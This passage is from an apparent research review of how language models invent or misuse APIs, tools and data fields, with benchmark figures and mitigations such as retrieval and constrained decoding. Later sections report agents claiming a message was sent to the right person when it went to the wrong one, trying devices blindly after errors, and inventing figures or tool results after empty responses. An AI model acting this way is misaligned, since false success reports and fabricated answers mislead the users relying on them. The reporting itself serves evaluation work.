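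Most of the errors in parameters and return types came from mixing up methods with the same name. For example, Java's `Hashtable` class has two methods called `remove`. One takes a key and returns the deleted value, while the other takes a key and a value and returns true or false. MagiCoder described a nonexistent version that takes one item and returns true or false. Some errors like this would cause no trouble in practice, because a program that called `remove` with a key and ignored the result would still work.

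An invented name can also start like a real one. One model suggested `createCompatibleGraphics()` for an array utility class. Java has no such method, but it does have `createCompatibleImage()` in another class. Wu and colleagues think the model went wrong after writing `createCompatible`.

In a second task, the models wrote short programs to demonstrate methods they had described correctly in the first. Between 39% and 55% of these programs left out the method, did not compile or failed when run. The true error rate could be higher, because Wu and colleagues did not check whether the programs that ran did the right thing.

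The results fit the theory that models make more mistakes with facts that are rare in their training data. The methods ChatGPT got right came from packages that appeared in about 50,000 public code repositories on average, compared with 17,000 for those it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and less popular packages also tended to have longer, more complicated method descriptions.

Repeating the request helped somewhat to identify errors. On average, each correct method ChatGPT gave appeared in 4.5 of the ten runs, and each wrong one in 2. Token probabilities were almost the same for correct and wrong methods, so a developer could judge a method better by how often it recurred across runs than by its token probabilities in one answer.

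### Filling gaps in real code

Zhuo and colleagues tested three coding models on filling gaps in code, a more typical task for a coding tool than listing methods from memory. They took Python and Java files from public repositories and hid a method name or the values passed to it. They tested 3,000 different calls in each language and compared each answer with the original programmer's code.

The researchers reviewed the mismatches by hand and accepted between 17% and 43% as correct, depending on the model and task. They sorted the rest into the four types of misuse described earlier. The published percentages are shares of the mismatches, not of all the code. Multiplying them by the share of answers that did not match gives a rough estimate of how often each model invented something.

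| Model and language | Method name matched the original | Estimated share of invented method names | Estimated share of invented parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder-7B, Python | 76% | 10% | 7% |
| StarCoder-7B, Java | 44% | 19% | 24% |
| GitHub Copilot, Python | 64% | 12% | 9% |
| GitHub Copilot, Java | 53% | 14% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 85% | 4% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Java | 61% | 10% | 12% |

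These estimates assume that the mismatches reviewed by hand were typical of the rest. The rates are lower than those for listing Java methods, probably in part because the surrounding code gives the model clues. The tests also used different models, so it is unclear from this comparison how much the clues helped. Qwen2.5-Coder, the newest of the three, invented the least in both languages.

Unsuitable calls made up 20% to 30% of the mismatched method names but only 4% to 7% of the mismatched parameters. In one example, a program had to find the point farthest from a reference point, which requires the length of a vector. The model chose `np.abs`, a real function, but one that returns the absolute value of each coordinate. The program might still run and return the wrong point.

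As with packages, the models had trouble with many of the same items. All three gave an answer different from the original for 721 of the 3,000 hidden Java method names. Zhuo and colleagues do not show that the models gave the same wrong answer, and some of the 721 may have had more than one acceptable answer. But the overlap suggests that some calls are hard for any model to recall or infer.

### Code that the model has never seen

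Public libraries are the easier case because models have seen many examples of them. Companies also write unpublished functions for their own use. *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using 200 code snippets from an internal project at Huawei. Half needed a call to a third-party library and half needed a function from the project itself.

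Chen and colleagues tested four small open models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters. On average, the models gave a hallucinated call in 12.75% of the third-party cases and 85.25% of the project-specific ones. These figures include misuse of existing functions as well as calls to invented ones. The larger models did only slightly better. A stronger model might guess more of the names from the surrounding code, but it could not remember a private function that was never in its training data.

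A sensible guess can be wrong. In one example, from a public Java project that simulates characters, a class records whether a character will react to an event. The correct method is `willReact`, but the model began to write `getReact`. Java methods that return a stored value often start with `get`, so the guess followed a common pattern that the project's programmer had not used.

A model may also misunderstand code that is in front of it. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammed, Ayad and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models 15 questions about specific places in open-source projects. They based the questions on reviewers' comments on proposed changes and graded every answer by hand. One question was about the difference between two ways of looking up an item in C++, which behave differently when the item is missing. A complete answer also had to explain that the item was never missing in this project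 and that C++ did not allow one of the two ways in that function.

The models, released up to 2025, made false statements in their answers to 58.3% of the questions on average. The best overall scores were 69% for Grok 4, 68.5% for Claude Opus 4 and 68% for GPT-5, but these came mostly from partial credit. No model answered more than two questions completely correctly in all three attempts.

The average score was 63.7% on the five questions about library behaviour and 55.0% on the four about the project's own code. The difference is in the same direction as in the Huawei result, but with so few questions, one unusually hard question could account for much of it.

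### Outdated calls

The tests described so far provide little information about calls that used to be correct, which Zhuo and colleagues largely left out. Wu and colleagues checked answers against Java 8, but their prompt mentioned only "Java". They would therefore have counted `String.isBlank`, added in Java 11, as an invented method. Some of the apparent inventions may be real methods from a later version.

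Developers who deprecate a library method advise programmers to stop using it, but often leave it working for years. Wu and colleagues found that deprecated calls were the problem in only 9 of 384 faulty programs from MagiCoder and 23 of 384 from ChatGPT. Such calls could still be common, because a program that runs despite using them would not normally be in a sample of failures.

A proper test must state the required version and run the code with that version installed. GitChameleon 2.0, a 2025 benchmark, does this for Python libraries. Otherwise, researchers can confuse three problems: the model does not remember the function, it remembers only an older form, or it used a newer form than the project supports. The remedy depends on the problem. Telling the model the version number may be enough if it remembers both forms, but not if the function changed after its training data ended.

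Any score on a test of what a model remembers also goes out of date. If a provider renames a field, a model that remembers the old name will get it wrong, although the model hasn't changed. This is a particular risk with web APIs, because the provider can change or close the old version for every user at once, whereas developers can often keep using an old version of a library.

### Requests to web APIs

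The Google Calendar task at the beginning of this report comes from WAPIIBench. This benchmark requires the model to write the full web request, while others, such as CloudAPIBench, test calls made through a cloud provider's own library. Maninger and colleagues included 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of four services. Slack has 174, the project management service Asana 167, Google Calendar 37 and Google Sheets 17.

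Gemini 1.5 Pro received the full specification of each service and wrote a task and the correct request for each endpoint. Automatic checks flagged 9 of the 395 pairs for correction. A manual review of all 395 then found problems in 58, such as tasks that could be understood in more than one way.

The models received only the name of the service, the task and the start of a JavaScript program. In the harder version, the program stopped just after `axios.`, so the model had to supply the HTTP method, the address and all the fields. In the easier version, the program already included the method and address, so the model had to supply only the fields.

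Maninger and colleagues compared each intercepted request with the correct one and also checked it against the service's specification. The second check distinguishes addresses that do not exist from real addresses that are wrong for the task. They call anything outside the specification "illegal".

The tests covered 21 open models and two commercial ones, all from 2024 or earlier. The table shows results for the best open model, another open model and the better commercial one. The figures for addresses and illegal fields cover only code that ran.

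| Measure | StarCoder2 (15B) | Code Llama (70B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole request correct | 26% | 30% | 60% |
| Correct address | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| Illegal address | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Request correct when the endpoint was given | 25% | 40% | 77% |
| Illegal fields when the endpoint was given | 14% | 9% | 5% |

Across the open models that produced usable code, 14% to 39% of the addresses were illegal. When these models were given the endpoint, 6% to 31% of the fields were illegal. GPT-4o did better on both measures but still failed on 40% of the complete requests, and on 23% when it was given the endpoint.

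GPT-4o wrote the correct address in 78% of the requests that ran. In 9%, it invented an address that isn't in the specification. In the remaining 13%, it used a real address that was wrong for the task, which a check against the specification would not catch.

The models were better at remembering values than names. Once GPT-4o had the right field name, it supplied the right value 95% of the time. But a request is correct only if every part is correct, so small error rates per field can add up. When given the endpoint, GPT-4o included 94% of the required fields on average, and 94% of the fields it wrote were correct, yet only 77% of its requests had no mistakes.

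Several Qwen2.5-Coder and Llama 3.1 models got almost nothing right in the harder version because they did not continue the program as instructed, so their low scores had little to do with memory. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0% to 37% when given the endpoint. Maninger and colleagues used the same prompt for every model to keep the comparison fair, and acknowledge that a better prompt might have raised some scores.

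The tasks are also simpler than much real work. They use few optional fields and often have placeholder values instead of realistic ones. The test does not cover rules that appear only in the written description of a field, or what the program does with the server's response. Most models did best on Google Calendar, so the results may be worse for less familiar services, but four services are too few to tell how much worse.

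Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, extended the benchmark in July 2026 with tasks from real JavaScript files on GitHub, covering 11 APIs. They mainly tested whether errors fall with documentation and constrained decoding, which blocks output that would break the specification. With both aids, the share of correct complete requests on the original tasks rose by 332% on average. For an average increase that large, at least one model must have started at about 23% or less, so some of the models they tested still had poor recall. This does not show how well the strongest models of 2026 would do from memory. GPT-4o's 60% should be read as a result for a 2024 model, not as a current limit.

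### Agents that can look things up

The error rates above do not apply directly to coding agents that can search a registry, read a library's source code or open a provider's documentation before writing a call. Churilov excluded agents from the package study for this reason and notes that retrieval could eliminate invented packages. That is plausible for names that nobody has registered, because one lookup shows that they do not exist.

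Memory still affects what the agent does. The agent may look up a name only when it is unsure, so it may not check a wrong name that it is confident in. Its first guess can also determine what it searches for. If it remembers the wrong endpoint and opens its documentation, it may find a valid description of an operation that the user did not want. A test that provides no documentation cannot measure how often agents look something up, whether they find the right page or whether they follow it.

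A memory test also can't measure how much harm a mistake does before the agent discovers it. For example, an agent might check whether a package exists by trying to install it. If an attacker has registered the name, malicious code may run during the installation, before the agent has read any documentation.

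## Tests with the documentation or data format supplied

Tests that supply documentation, a schema or a list of tools show how many errors come from memory and how many have other causes, such as finding the wrong page or misusing the right one.

### Rare and common functions

*On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) tested models with and without documentation on CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 short Python tasks. Each prompt contains a program that stops just before a call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service, and the model must write that one call. The researchers classed a function as rare if it appears at most 10 times in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and as common if it appears more than 100 times. They counted a call as valid if its arguments fit the function's definition, whether or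 not their values made sense.

Without documentation, GPT-4o wrote valid calls for 94% of the common functions and 39% of the rare ones. All the other models tested also did worse on the rare functions.

Jain and colleagues then gave StarCoder2-3B, a small open model, the correct documentation page for every task, and its share of valid calls rose from 42% to 89%. The list of required and optional arguments alone raised the share to 87% and took about 53 tokens, compared with 685 for the full page. The function's name or description alone raised it to only 53%.

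In practice, a search sometimes returns the wrong page. To see how much this matters, the researchers simulated a search that found the right page half the time. The results for GPT-4o were:

| When GPT-4o received documentation | Valid calls, common functions | Valid calls, rare functions | Valid calls, all functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 94% | 39% | 66% |
| Always | 55% | 48% | 51% |
| Only when a rule called for it | 94% | 55% | 75% |

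With documentation for every task, GPT-4o did better on rare functions but much worse on common ones. Both scores were close to 50%, which was how often the search found the right page. This suggests that GPT-4o usually followed whatever page it received, even when its own memory was right. With StarCoder2-3B, documentation lowered scores on common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time.

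Under the rule in the last row, the model first drafts the call, and the system looks up documentation if the function name in the draft does not exist or if the model gave any token in the name a probability below 0.8. With GPT-4o, the rule triggered a lookup for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones. The rule can't catch an error when the model confidently chooses a real function that is wrong for the task.

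The rule depends on token probabilities, which Wu and colleagues found to be almost the same for correct and wrong Java methods. Jain and colleagues found them much more useful, possibly because they used the lowest probability in the name, so a single low-probability token was enough to trigger a lookup. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so it is unclear how well the 0.8 threshold would work elsewhere.

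### What newer tools do with documentation

The 2026 follow-up by Maninger and colleagues tested retrieval on web APIs with 24 open models and two from OpenAI, most from 2024 or earlier. For each task, a search program selected the five endpoints whose descriptions best matched the request and added their documentation to the prompt. These five included the right endpoint 95% of the time, so most of the remaining errors came from how the models used the documentation.

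On the original benchmark, retrieval raised the open models' average share of correct complete requests from 13% to 22%. It made almost no difference when the prompt already included the endpoint, or on the 28 tasks from real code. The models invented names less often in all these tests, but started adding optional fields that nobody had asked for. One was Asana's `opt_pretty`, a debugging option that makes responses easier to read and appears in the documentation of every Asana endpoint.

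The benchmark counts a request with an unrequested field, such as `opt_pretty`, as wrong. That field would do little harm in practice, but an unnecessary `sendUpdates` in a Google Calendar request, for example, could email every guest.

When coding agents choose what to read, they seem to open API references rarely. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) examined 557 real coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions when an agent consulted documentation. Only about 40 of these (1.3%) involved an API reference, while 60.5% involved instruction files for agents or the agents' own notes. Errors prompted only 7.5% of the consultations. These figures do not show how often an API reference would have helped, since agents may not have needed one in many sessions.

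Even an agent that opens the right page may not receive its contents. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) recorded how nine agents fetch documentation. Only Aider and OpenCode used a full browser, which runs the scripts on a page. The others, including Claude Code and Cursor, received only the text the server first sends. If a provider's website uses scripts to load its list of fields, these agents may get a page without the list and have to rely on memory.

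Some developers are trying to filter documentation before the model sees it. The system in *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) searches the web for a library's official pages, extracts the import lines and usage examples, then discards outdated or irrelevant material before passing the rest to the model that writes the code. This could reduce the problem of extra fields if the filter can tell which fields the task needs.

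### Blocking names that do not exist

Constrained decoding prevents invented names by blocking, at each step, every token that would break the schema. Suppose a model is creating the Los Angeles calendar and has just written `time` at the start of a field name. The next step works like this, with invented probabilities:

1. The model gives `_zone` a probability of 60%, `Zone` 35% and `out` 5%.
2. A checking program compares each option with the schema. The only field for this endpoint that begins with `time` is `timeZone`, so the program sets the probabilities of `_zone` and `out` to zero.
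3. `Zone` is the only option left, so its probability becomes 100% and the software adds it to the request.

The model has now written the right name, although it gave the wrong one a higher probability. But the checking program would also have allowed the model to begin with `location`, another legal field, and put the time zone there. If the schema requires only text, the program would accept "Pacific Time" as the value of `timeZone`. A schema that lists the permitted time zones would block that value but would still allow a wrong zone, such as the one for Denver.

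Constrained decoding can also turn an explicit error into a silent one. When it blocks an invented field name, the model has to continue with a valid one, which may mean something else.

Maninger and colleagues wrote a program that converts an API's specification into such constraints. The constraints first limit the HTTP method, then the address, then the fields allowed at that address and the type of each value. The model can't finish the list of fields until it has included all the required ones.

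This reduced invented endpoints and fields to zero for every model. Maninger and colleagues report average relative gains of 209% for complete requests and 143% when the prompt included the endpoint. These percentages are large partly because many models started with very low scores. On average, the models wrote 28% of complete requests correctly, up from 13%, and 57% when given the endpoint, up from 26%.

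With the constraint, the share of complete requests that failed to run rose from 8% to 19%. Maninger and colleagues suggest that blocking tokens may push a model into text it would not normally write. Although 81% of the constrained requests ran, only 28% were correct, so roughly half ran and contained only legal names but were still wrong.

Combining constraints with documentation produced the best individual scores, 67% for complete requests and 73% when the endpoint was given. The combination was less reliable than constraints alone, because some models again added unnecessary fields. On the tasks from real code, the combination lowered the scores of 9 models for complete requests, compared with 6 for constraints alone.

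Maninger and colleagues could not apply their constraints to OpenAI's models, which are closed. With constraints, Code Llama (70B) reached 72% when given the endpoint, compared with 59% for GPT-4o without them. But GPT-4o had scored 77% in their first study, before they changed the prompt and the software, so this comparison is weak evidence that a constrained open model can beat a stronger commercial one.

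### The right format with the wrong value

A request with the right fields still needs the right values, and a model often has to take them from an email, a document or a meeting. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 21 models do this. Each prompt contained a text, a question and a schema, and the model had to answer in JSON, the format with braces used in the calendar request. In the main test, no software forced the models to follow the schema.

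The texts came from Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and recorded meetings. The researchers converted the documents and recordings to text beforehand, so the results do not depend on how well a model processes images or audio.

| Source | Records | Answers that matched the schema, worst to best model | Best share of values exactly right | Best share of answers with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
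| Text | 5,000 | 86% to 99.97% | 83.0% (GLM-4.7) | 52.6% |
| Image transcripts | 209 | 75% to 99.5% | 67.2% (Gemma 4 31B) | 13.0% |
| Audio transcripts | 115 | 54% to 99.1% | 23.7% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.9% or less |

On ordinary text, most models matched the schema almost every time. GPT-5.4's answers matched it 99.97% of the time, but fewer than half were entirely correct. In one meeting, participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35, but a model wrote "25 to 35". The answer had the right field and type, so checking its format would not reveal the error.

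The scoring makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A value had to match the reference answer exactly, so "United States" was wrong if the answer was "American". Correct items in the wrong order also counted as errors. Singh and colleagues also provide a score that gives partial credit for shared words, on which the best results were 88.7% for text, 83.7% for image transcripts and 46.4% for audio transcripts. Exact matching explains much of the low score for images, but even with partial credit the models did badly on the audio transcripts of meetings.

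An answer that broke the schema also scored zero for all its values. On audio transcripts, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the schema 86% of the time. Counting only the answers that matched would raise its share of exact values from 23.7% to about 28%, so format errors were not the main problem.

Singh and colleagues tested whether enforcing the schema would help three models on the meeting transcripts. With enforcement, the share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers that matched the schema rose from 86% to 96%, but the share of correct values rose only from 23.7% to 27.0%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview improved by similar amounts. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse on both measures. It is odd that fewer of its answers matched the schema when the schema was enforced. One possible cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens, since an answer cut off partway through does not match the schema.

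The researchers turned off reasoning where they could, and used the lowest setting for GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and one other model. They consider this typical of how companies use models to extract data. The results therefore do not show how much better the models would do if they worked through a long transcript before answering.

The researchers' own model, Interfaze-Beta, came sixth overall in the ranking, which does not suggest strong favouritism, but they chose the data, the schemas and the scoring. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check the reference answers, which people had prepared, and that model then came first on the audio transcripts. The ranking would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the tests. The gap between correct format and correct values is less open to doubt, because it appears in all 21 models.

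### Choosing from a list of tools

To let a model call tools, the harness usually gives it a short list of functions with their names, descriptions and fields. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this. The leaderboard compares the structure of a model's call with the expected structure, so the testers don't have to run every tool.

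*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) reports results for 14 models on 309 tasks from version 4 of the leaderboard. On average, the models got 78.6% of the tasks right when they wrote calls in JSON and 77.0% when they wrote a program that called the tools. The table shows the JSON averages separately for the leaderboard's original questions and those users contributed.

| Task | Original questions | Users' questions |
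|---|---|---|
| One function supplied, one call needed | 86.1% | 76.6% |
| Several functions supplied, one call needed | 95.4% | 73.1% |
| Several calls needed | 85.5% | 66.1% |

The margins of error are between 9 and 18 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The figures are averages, so the strongest models may do considerably better. Still, the models were less accurate on users' questions in all three rows, which suggests that tidy test questions make tool calling look easier than it is.

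The 309 tasks cover only single requests. The leaderboard also has longer conversations, including some in which the model has to notice that the function the user needs is missing. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) tested two small models on 60 tasks of this kind. Gemma 4 E4B got none right, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters got 11.7%. Extra training raised these scores to 15.6% and 31.7%. Larger models probably do better, but a model can evidently fill in calls fairly well and still not recognise when it has no suitable function.

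### When the right tool is missing

In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether training models to reason makes this problem worse. They wrote questions, such as a request for the current time in a particular town, that a model could answer only with one of 296 tools. In one version of the test the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The right response was to admit that the necessary tool was missing. A second model judged whether the first had invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one.

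A harness would normally reject a call to a tool it does not have. The greater danger is that the model also invents the tool's result and, for example, gives the user a made-up time as if it came from a clock.

In the first experiment, Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to reason about tool use. As its score on the training task improved, it also invented or misused tools more often. In the second, they trained the same model on school mathematics to check whether practising with tools had caused the increase, and tool errors rose again.

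The third experiment compared existing models with and without reasoning. When no tools were available, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 invented tools in 74.3% of tests, compared with 34.8% for the ordinary version. These two versions differ in more than reasoning. Qwen3 allows a fairer comparison because reasoning can be turned on and off in the same model. When only an irrelevant tool was available, reasoning raised the error rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 36.2% to 56.8%, but raised that of the 32-billion-parameter version only from 46.6% to 50.7%. With no tools, Qwen3's error rates were below 9% in every case, and the increase for the smaller model was about four questions out of 296.

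In the fourth experiment, Yin and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool tasks with the same settings. One copy had to write out its reasoning before each call, and the other had to call the tool directly.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Tool errors with no tools | Tool errors with an irrelevant tool | Score on the training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
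| Calling tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

This is the best evidence that reasoning caused the increase, because the researchers changed only the reasoning requirement. But the copy that reasoned also learned the training task much better, and that task rewarded successful tool use. This better learning, rather than the reasoning itself, may have made it use tools too readily. Comparing the two copies when they had the same score on the task would help separate these explanations.

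Yin and colleagues claim only an association and acknowledge that they lack a complete causal explanation. They ruled out a general loss of the ability to follow instructions, since the model's scores on two tests of that ability fell by less than 3 points. All their models were fairly small and open, so the results may not apply to the strongest reasoning models of 2026.

When the model had no tools, telling it not to use tools it did not have lowered its error rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of good and bad answers lowered the rate to 55.8%, but reduced the model's score on the tool task from 0.45 to 0.34. The good answers included correct calls when a tool was available, so the score did not fall simply because the training taught the model to refuse.

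### When the tools are awkward to use

Real services have odd formatting rules, confusing names and responses full of irrelevant material. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) added eight kinds of such complications to a simulated system with 86 functions. The prompt included the full documentation, which took up about 34,000 tokens. Five of the eight kinds are absent from version 3 of the Berkeley leaderboard.

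The researchers tested ten models from 2025 or earlier, including Claude Sonnet 4. In the tests of four complications one at a time, the average share of correct calls was 61.9% without the complication and 55.2% with it. Irrelevant material in the responses, such as advertisements, did the most damage and lowered the average from 59.8% to 47.0%. (The paper calls this a 27.3% drop, but that divides the loss by the lower score. Measured from the higher one, the drop is 21%.)

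In one conversation, an agent searched for quick recipes and correctly left the sponsored results out of its list. The user then asked for more about the fifth and seventh recipes, and the agent opened two of the sponsored results.

Agents also ignored clearly stated instructions. The documentation required them to turn on a device before changing its colour, but Claude Sonnet 4 skipped that step in more than 30% of the relevant conversations, and GPT-OSS-120B did so in about 10%. In another case, an agent had to identify a parcel as `UPS-16`, with the carrier's name first, but wrote only `16`.

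Reasoning generally helped in these tests. When the tests included complications, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 67.5% with reasoning and 63.6% without it, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B beat the ordinary version by a similar margin. This does not contradict the results of Yin and colleagues, because here the right function usually existed and the difficulty was using it properly. How much reasoning helps may therefore depend on whether the task is possible with the tools available.

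The most serious failures came after a function returned an error. In one test, a user asked the agent to play something on the bedroom television, but the system could not retrieve the list of devices. The agent tried one device number after another when it should have reported the problem. In a real system, this might have reached someone else's television.

In another test, a user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them. The message history was temporarily limited to recent items, and the error message implied that a smaller request would work. The agent instead looked up the user's contacts, chose John Hill because he was listed first, sent him a message and reported that it had arrived. *Beyond Perfect APIs* describes such false reports of success as occasional, and the examples do not show how often they happen. Every function the agent called was in the documentation,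 so checking the function names against it would not have caught the mistake. The user could have noticed the wrong recipient in the agent's report, but only after the agent had sent the message.

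## Probes of live services that accept wrong requests without an error

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sent four requests to a commercial service that searches records of people and their employers. The requests differed only in how they gave a person's rank and the size of the company, and the service reported success for all four.

| Request | Number of employees | Rank | Records found |
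|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `51,200` | `vp` | 28,417 |
| 2 | `51,200` | `vice_president` | 0 |
| 3 | `51-200` | `vp` | 160,884 |
| 4 | left out | `vp` | 160,884 |

Request 1 correctly uses `vp`, the service's term for a vice president, and a comma for the range, so `51,200` means 51 to 200 employees. Request 2 uses a reasonable synonym that the service doesn't support, and it gets a silent empty result, which looks as if companies of this size have no vice presidents. Request 3 uses a hyphen instead of the comma. The service ignored the range and counted vice presidents at companies of every size, which is why the total is the same as for request 4. This silent drop is harder to notice than the empty result because a large number looks plausible, while a zero might make a careful user suspicious.

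At a different people-search service in the study, `vp` itself returns zero, and the accepted term is `executive`.

Some servers ignore parts of a request on purpose. HL7, which publishes a standard for exchanging health records, advises servers to ignore search parameters they don't recognise, partly because other software on the network may have added them. A program can ask for an error instead, but the server doesn't have to comply. HL7 does require servers to list the parameters they used so that programs can detect a dropped filter, whereas the people-search service gave no such indication.

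### The differential probe

Nothing in the response to request 3 shows that the service ignored the range. To detect such cases, Li and colleagues compare three calls:

1. The base call leaves out the parameter under test.
2. The valid call adds the parameter with a value the service accepts.
3. The altered call adds the parameter with a changed value.

The probes record the number of results in each response and the identity of the first five. In the example, request 1 is the valid call, request 3 is the altered call and request 4 is the base call. The altered call and the base call have the same result, so the service must have discarded the range.

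| Response to the altered call | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| An error | Honest error |
| Same as the valid call | The service understood the variant |
| Empty, although the valid call found something | Silent empty result |
| Same as the base call | Silent drop |
| Anything else | The service read the value as something different |

The altered values imitate mistakes that a language model might make, such as synonyms, plurals, different capitalization or a misspelled parameter name. A program generates them from the schema and a short list of synonyms, so nobody has to write separate tests for each service.

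The comparison is an older idea called metamorphic testing, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. *Metamorphic Testing of RESTful Web APIs* (Segura, Parejo and colleagues, 2018) describes an album search on Spotify that gave a total of 21 matches, but 27 when repeated with more results per page. Page size should not affect the total, so the difference revealed a bug even though nobody knew the correct total. Segura and colleagues found 11 problems in the Spotify and YouTube APIs this way.

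Live services also change from one moment to the next. One base query in *SilentProbe* returned 3,216,043 results and then 3,216,042. The researchers therefore sent each base call twice to measure how much the result varied. They also repeated every call that returned a client error, because one company returned the bad-request code when it was only limiting traffic.

The researchers excluded a parameter if the valid call gave the same result as the base call, because the probe could not then detect a drop. This removed 42 of the 135 parameters they tried. The service may always ignore some of these, in which case the true rate of silent failure is higher than the study reports. The researchers excluded another 22 because the service rejected the value that was supposed to be valid, which left 71.

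### Rules in the schema and rules in sentences

Li and colleagues conclude that the form in which a provider publishes its rules predicts silent failures. Software can check a rule in the schema, but a rule that appears only in a written description depends on the caller to follow it.

An initial audit covered 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API specifications, without calling any of the services. Only 15.2% of the parameters had any machine-checkable constraint, such as an enumeration, a required format or a numerical limit. That figure overstates the problem, because many parameters need no constraint. A calendar's title, for example, can be any text.

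Rules that appear in the description but not in the schema are more worrying. The audit found that only the description gave the list of accepted values for 0.3% of parameters, the format for 1.6% and a numerical limit for 0.5%. These shares are small, but a specification covers 288 parameters on average, and 40.1% of the specifications had at least one such rule.

The researchers then scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 companies, all made through Monid, an intermediary that offers many companies' services through one API. Excluding the altered calls that a service understood, 44 of the 61 calls that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently, compared with none of the 111 that broke a machine-checkable rule.

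Monid checks each request against the schema before passing it to the company that provides the service, and this check produced 110 of the 111 errors. The companies never received those requests, so the errors show the effect of enforcing the schema but not whether the companies enforce it themselves. A program that called one of them directly might get a silent failure from the same mistake. The 44 silent failures are better evidence about the companies, because those requests passed Monid's check and went wrong afterwards.

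The check also misses some parameters that are not in the schema. When the researchers sent one to five endpoints, four returned normal results and one rejected it. A misspelled name such as `time_zone` could get through too. When Monid did reject a value, its message named the parameter and listed the accepted values, which gives a model what it needs to try again. In their own 14 rejections, the companies said only that the input was invalid.

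All four authors disclose that they are affiliated with Monid. The results are unflattering to the companies Monid works with, as they point out, but the finding that a checking intermediary prevents silent failures favours the kind of product Monid sells. They have published their code and an identifier for every call, so others can check the measurements.

The sample is also limited to services that were available through Monid, did not change any data and cost at most two cents per call. Three companies account for 35 of the 64 silent failures in a breakdown by company, which seems to include some calls that the main analysis left out. The 44 of 61 is therefore a poor estimate of how often prose rules fail elsewhere. Silent failures also occur outside Monid's suppliers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026)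 found them in 11 of 15 public research APIs and tested a harness that withholds suspect results.

### Twelve models and an unpublished list

A program had made the altered calls, so Li and colleagues also tested whether language models make such mistakes by themselves. They gave 12 models, including Llama 3.3 and the much newer Grok 4.6, a tool for searching people by department, rank and email status. None of the three parameters had an enumeration, which is a formal list of accepted values. The descriptions of rank and email status listed the accepted values, but the department description gave only one example, "executive", although at least 18 terms work.

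The researchers asked in ordinary English for engineers and for staff in human resources, customer service and information security. In all 88 scored attempts, the models chose a department name that the service did not recognise, and the search returned no results. For example, the service accepts `hr` but not `human_resources`. Only 9 of 178 attempts failed with the two parameters whose accepted values were documented. When asked for people with a "verified" email address, the models translated this to the accepted term `valid` every time.

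The researchers then added the accepted departments to the schema as an enumeration and changed nothing else. Failures fell to 0 of 89, which is strong evidence that the missing list caused them.

The 88 failures involve one parameter at one service, on tasks the researchers chose because the service does not accept their obvious wording. These failures therefore do not show that models always fail when a description gives only an example. The control, a request for marketing staff, worked. The models also tended to write identical requests, so the experiment's 815 tool calls included only 44 distinct ones.

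The 0 of 89 shows that the models used accepted terms, but it doesn't show that users got the people they asked for. The service rejects `engineering`, `engineering_technical` and `technical`, so a model asked for engineers may have to use a less exact department such as `it`.

The tool showed the models only three of the endpoint's twenty parameters. When the researchers had earlier shown them all twenty, two models filled in, on every call, a parameter whose value they could not know, such as a marker for the next page of results, while five others never did. One model put an asterisk in every field. Some models may therefore make more mistakes with a tool that shows every parameter than they did in this test.

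### What the agents told their users

In a further test, the models received the real responses, could make more calls, and then had to answer the user. Of 192 runs, 94 ended with an empty result. Another language model classified the answers and could put an answer in more than one category.

| Outcome after an empty result | Share of the 94 runs |
|---|---|
| Agent tried again | 12% |
| Agent recovered a result | 0% |
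| Answer claimed that no such people exist | 41% |
| Answer claimed this without any caveat | 28% |
| Answer gave an invented figure | 12% |

One agent answered, "There are no people working in engineering roles at US companies." Another said about 120,000 people worked in human resources, although the tool had returned nothing. In the control runs, where the search returned real data, the agents did not claim that no such people existed, so the empty results caused those claims.

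Li and colleagues describe the 12% as the share of failures that agents detected, but they actually counted retries. In three of the seven retry sequences they print, the agent just sent the same value again. Other agents evidently suspected the cause but didn't act on it. For example, a model from Anthropic suggested that the department filter might need a different value, but still gave zero as its answer.

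The retries failed because the agents searched among synonyms. One tried `information security`, `security` and `cybersecurity`, but the accepted term was `it`, a broader department. Each attempt returned zero, so the agent could not tell whether it was getting closer. Li and colleagues conclude that a search through synonyms cannot find a vocabulary the model has never seen. That is true of the security task but too strong as a general rule, because an agent looking for human resources staff could have tried `hr`. None of the printed retries involves that task.

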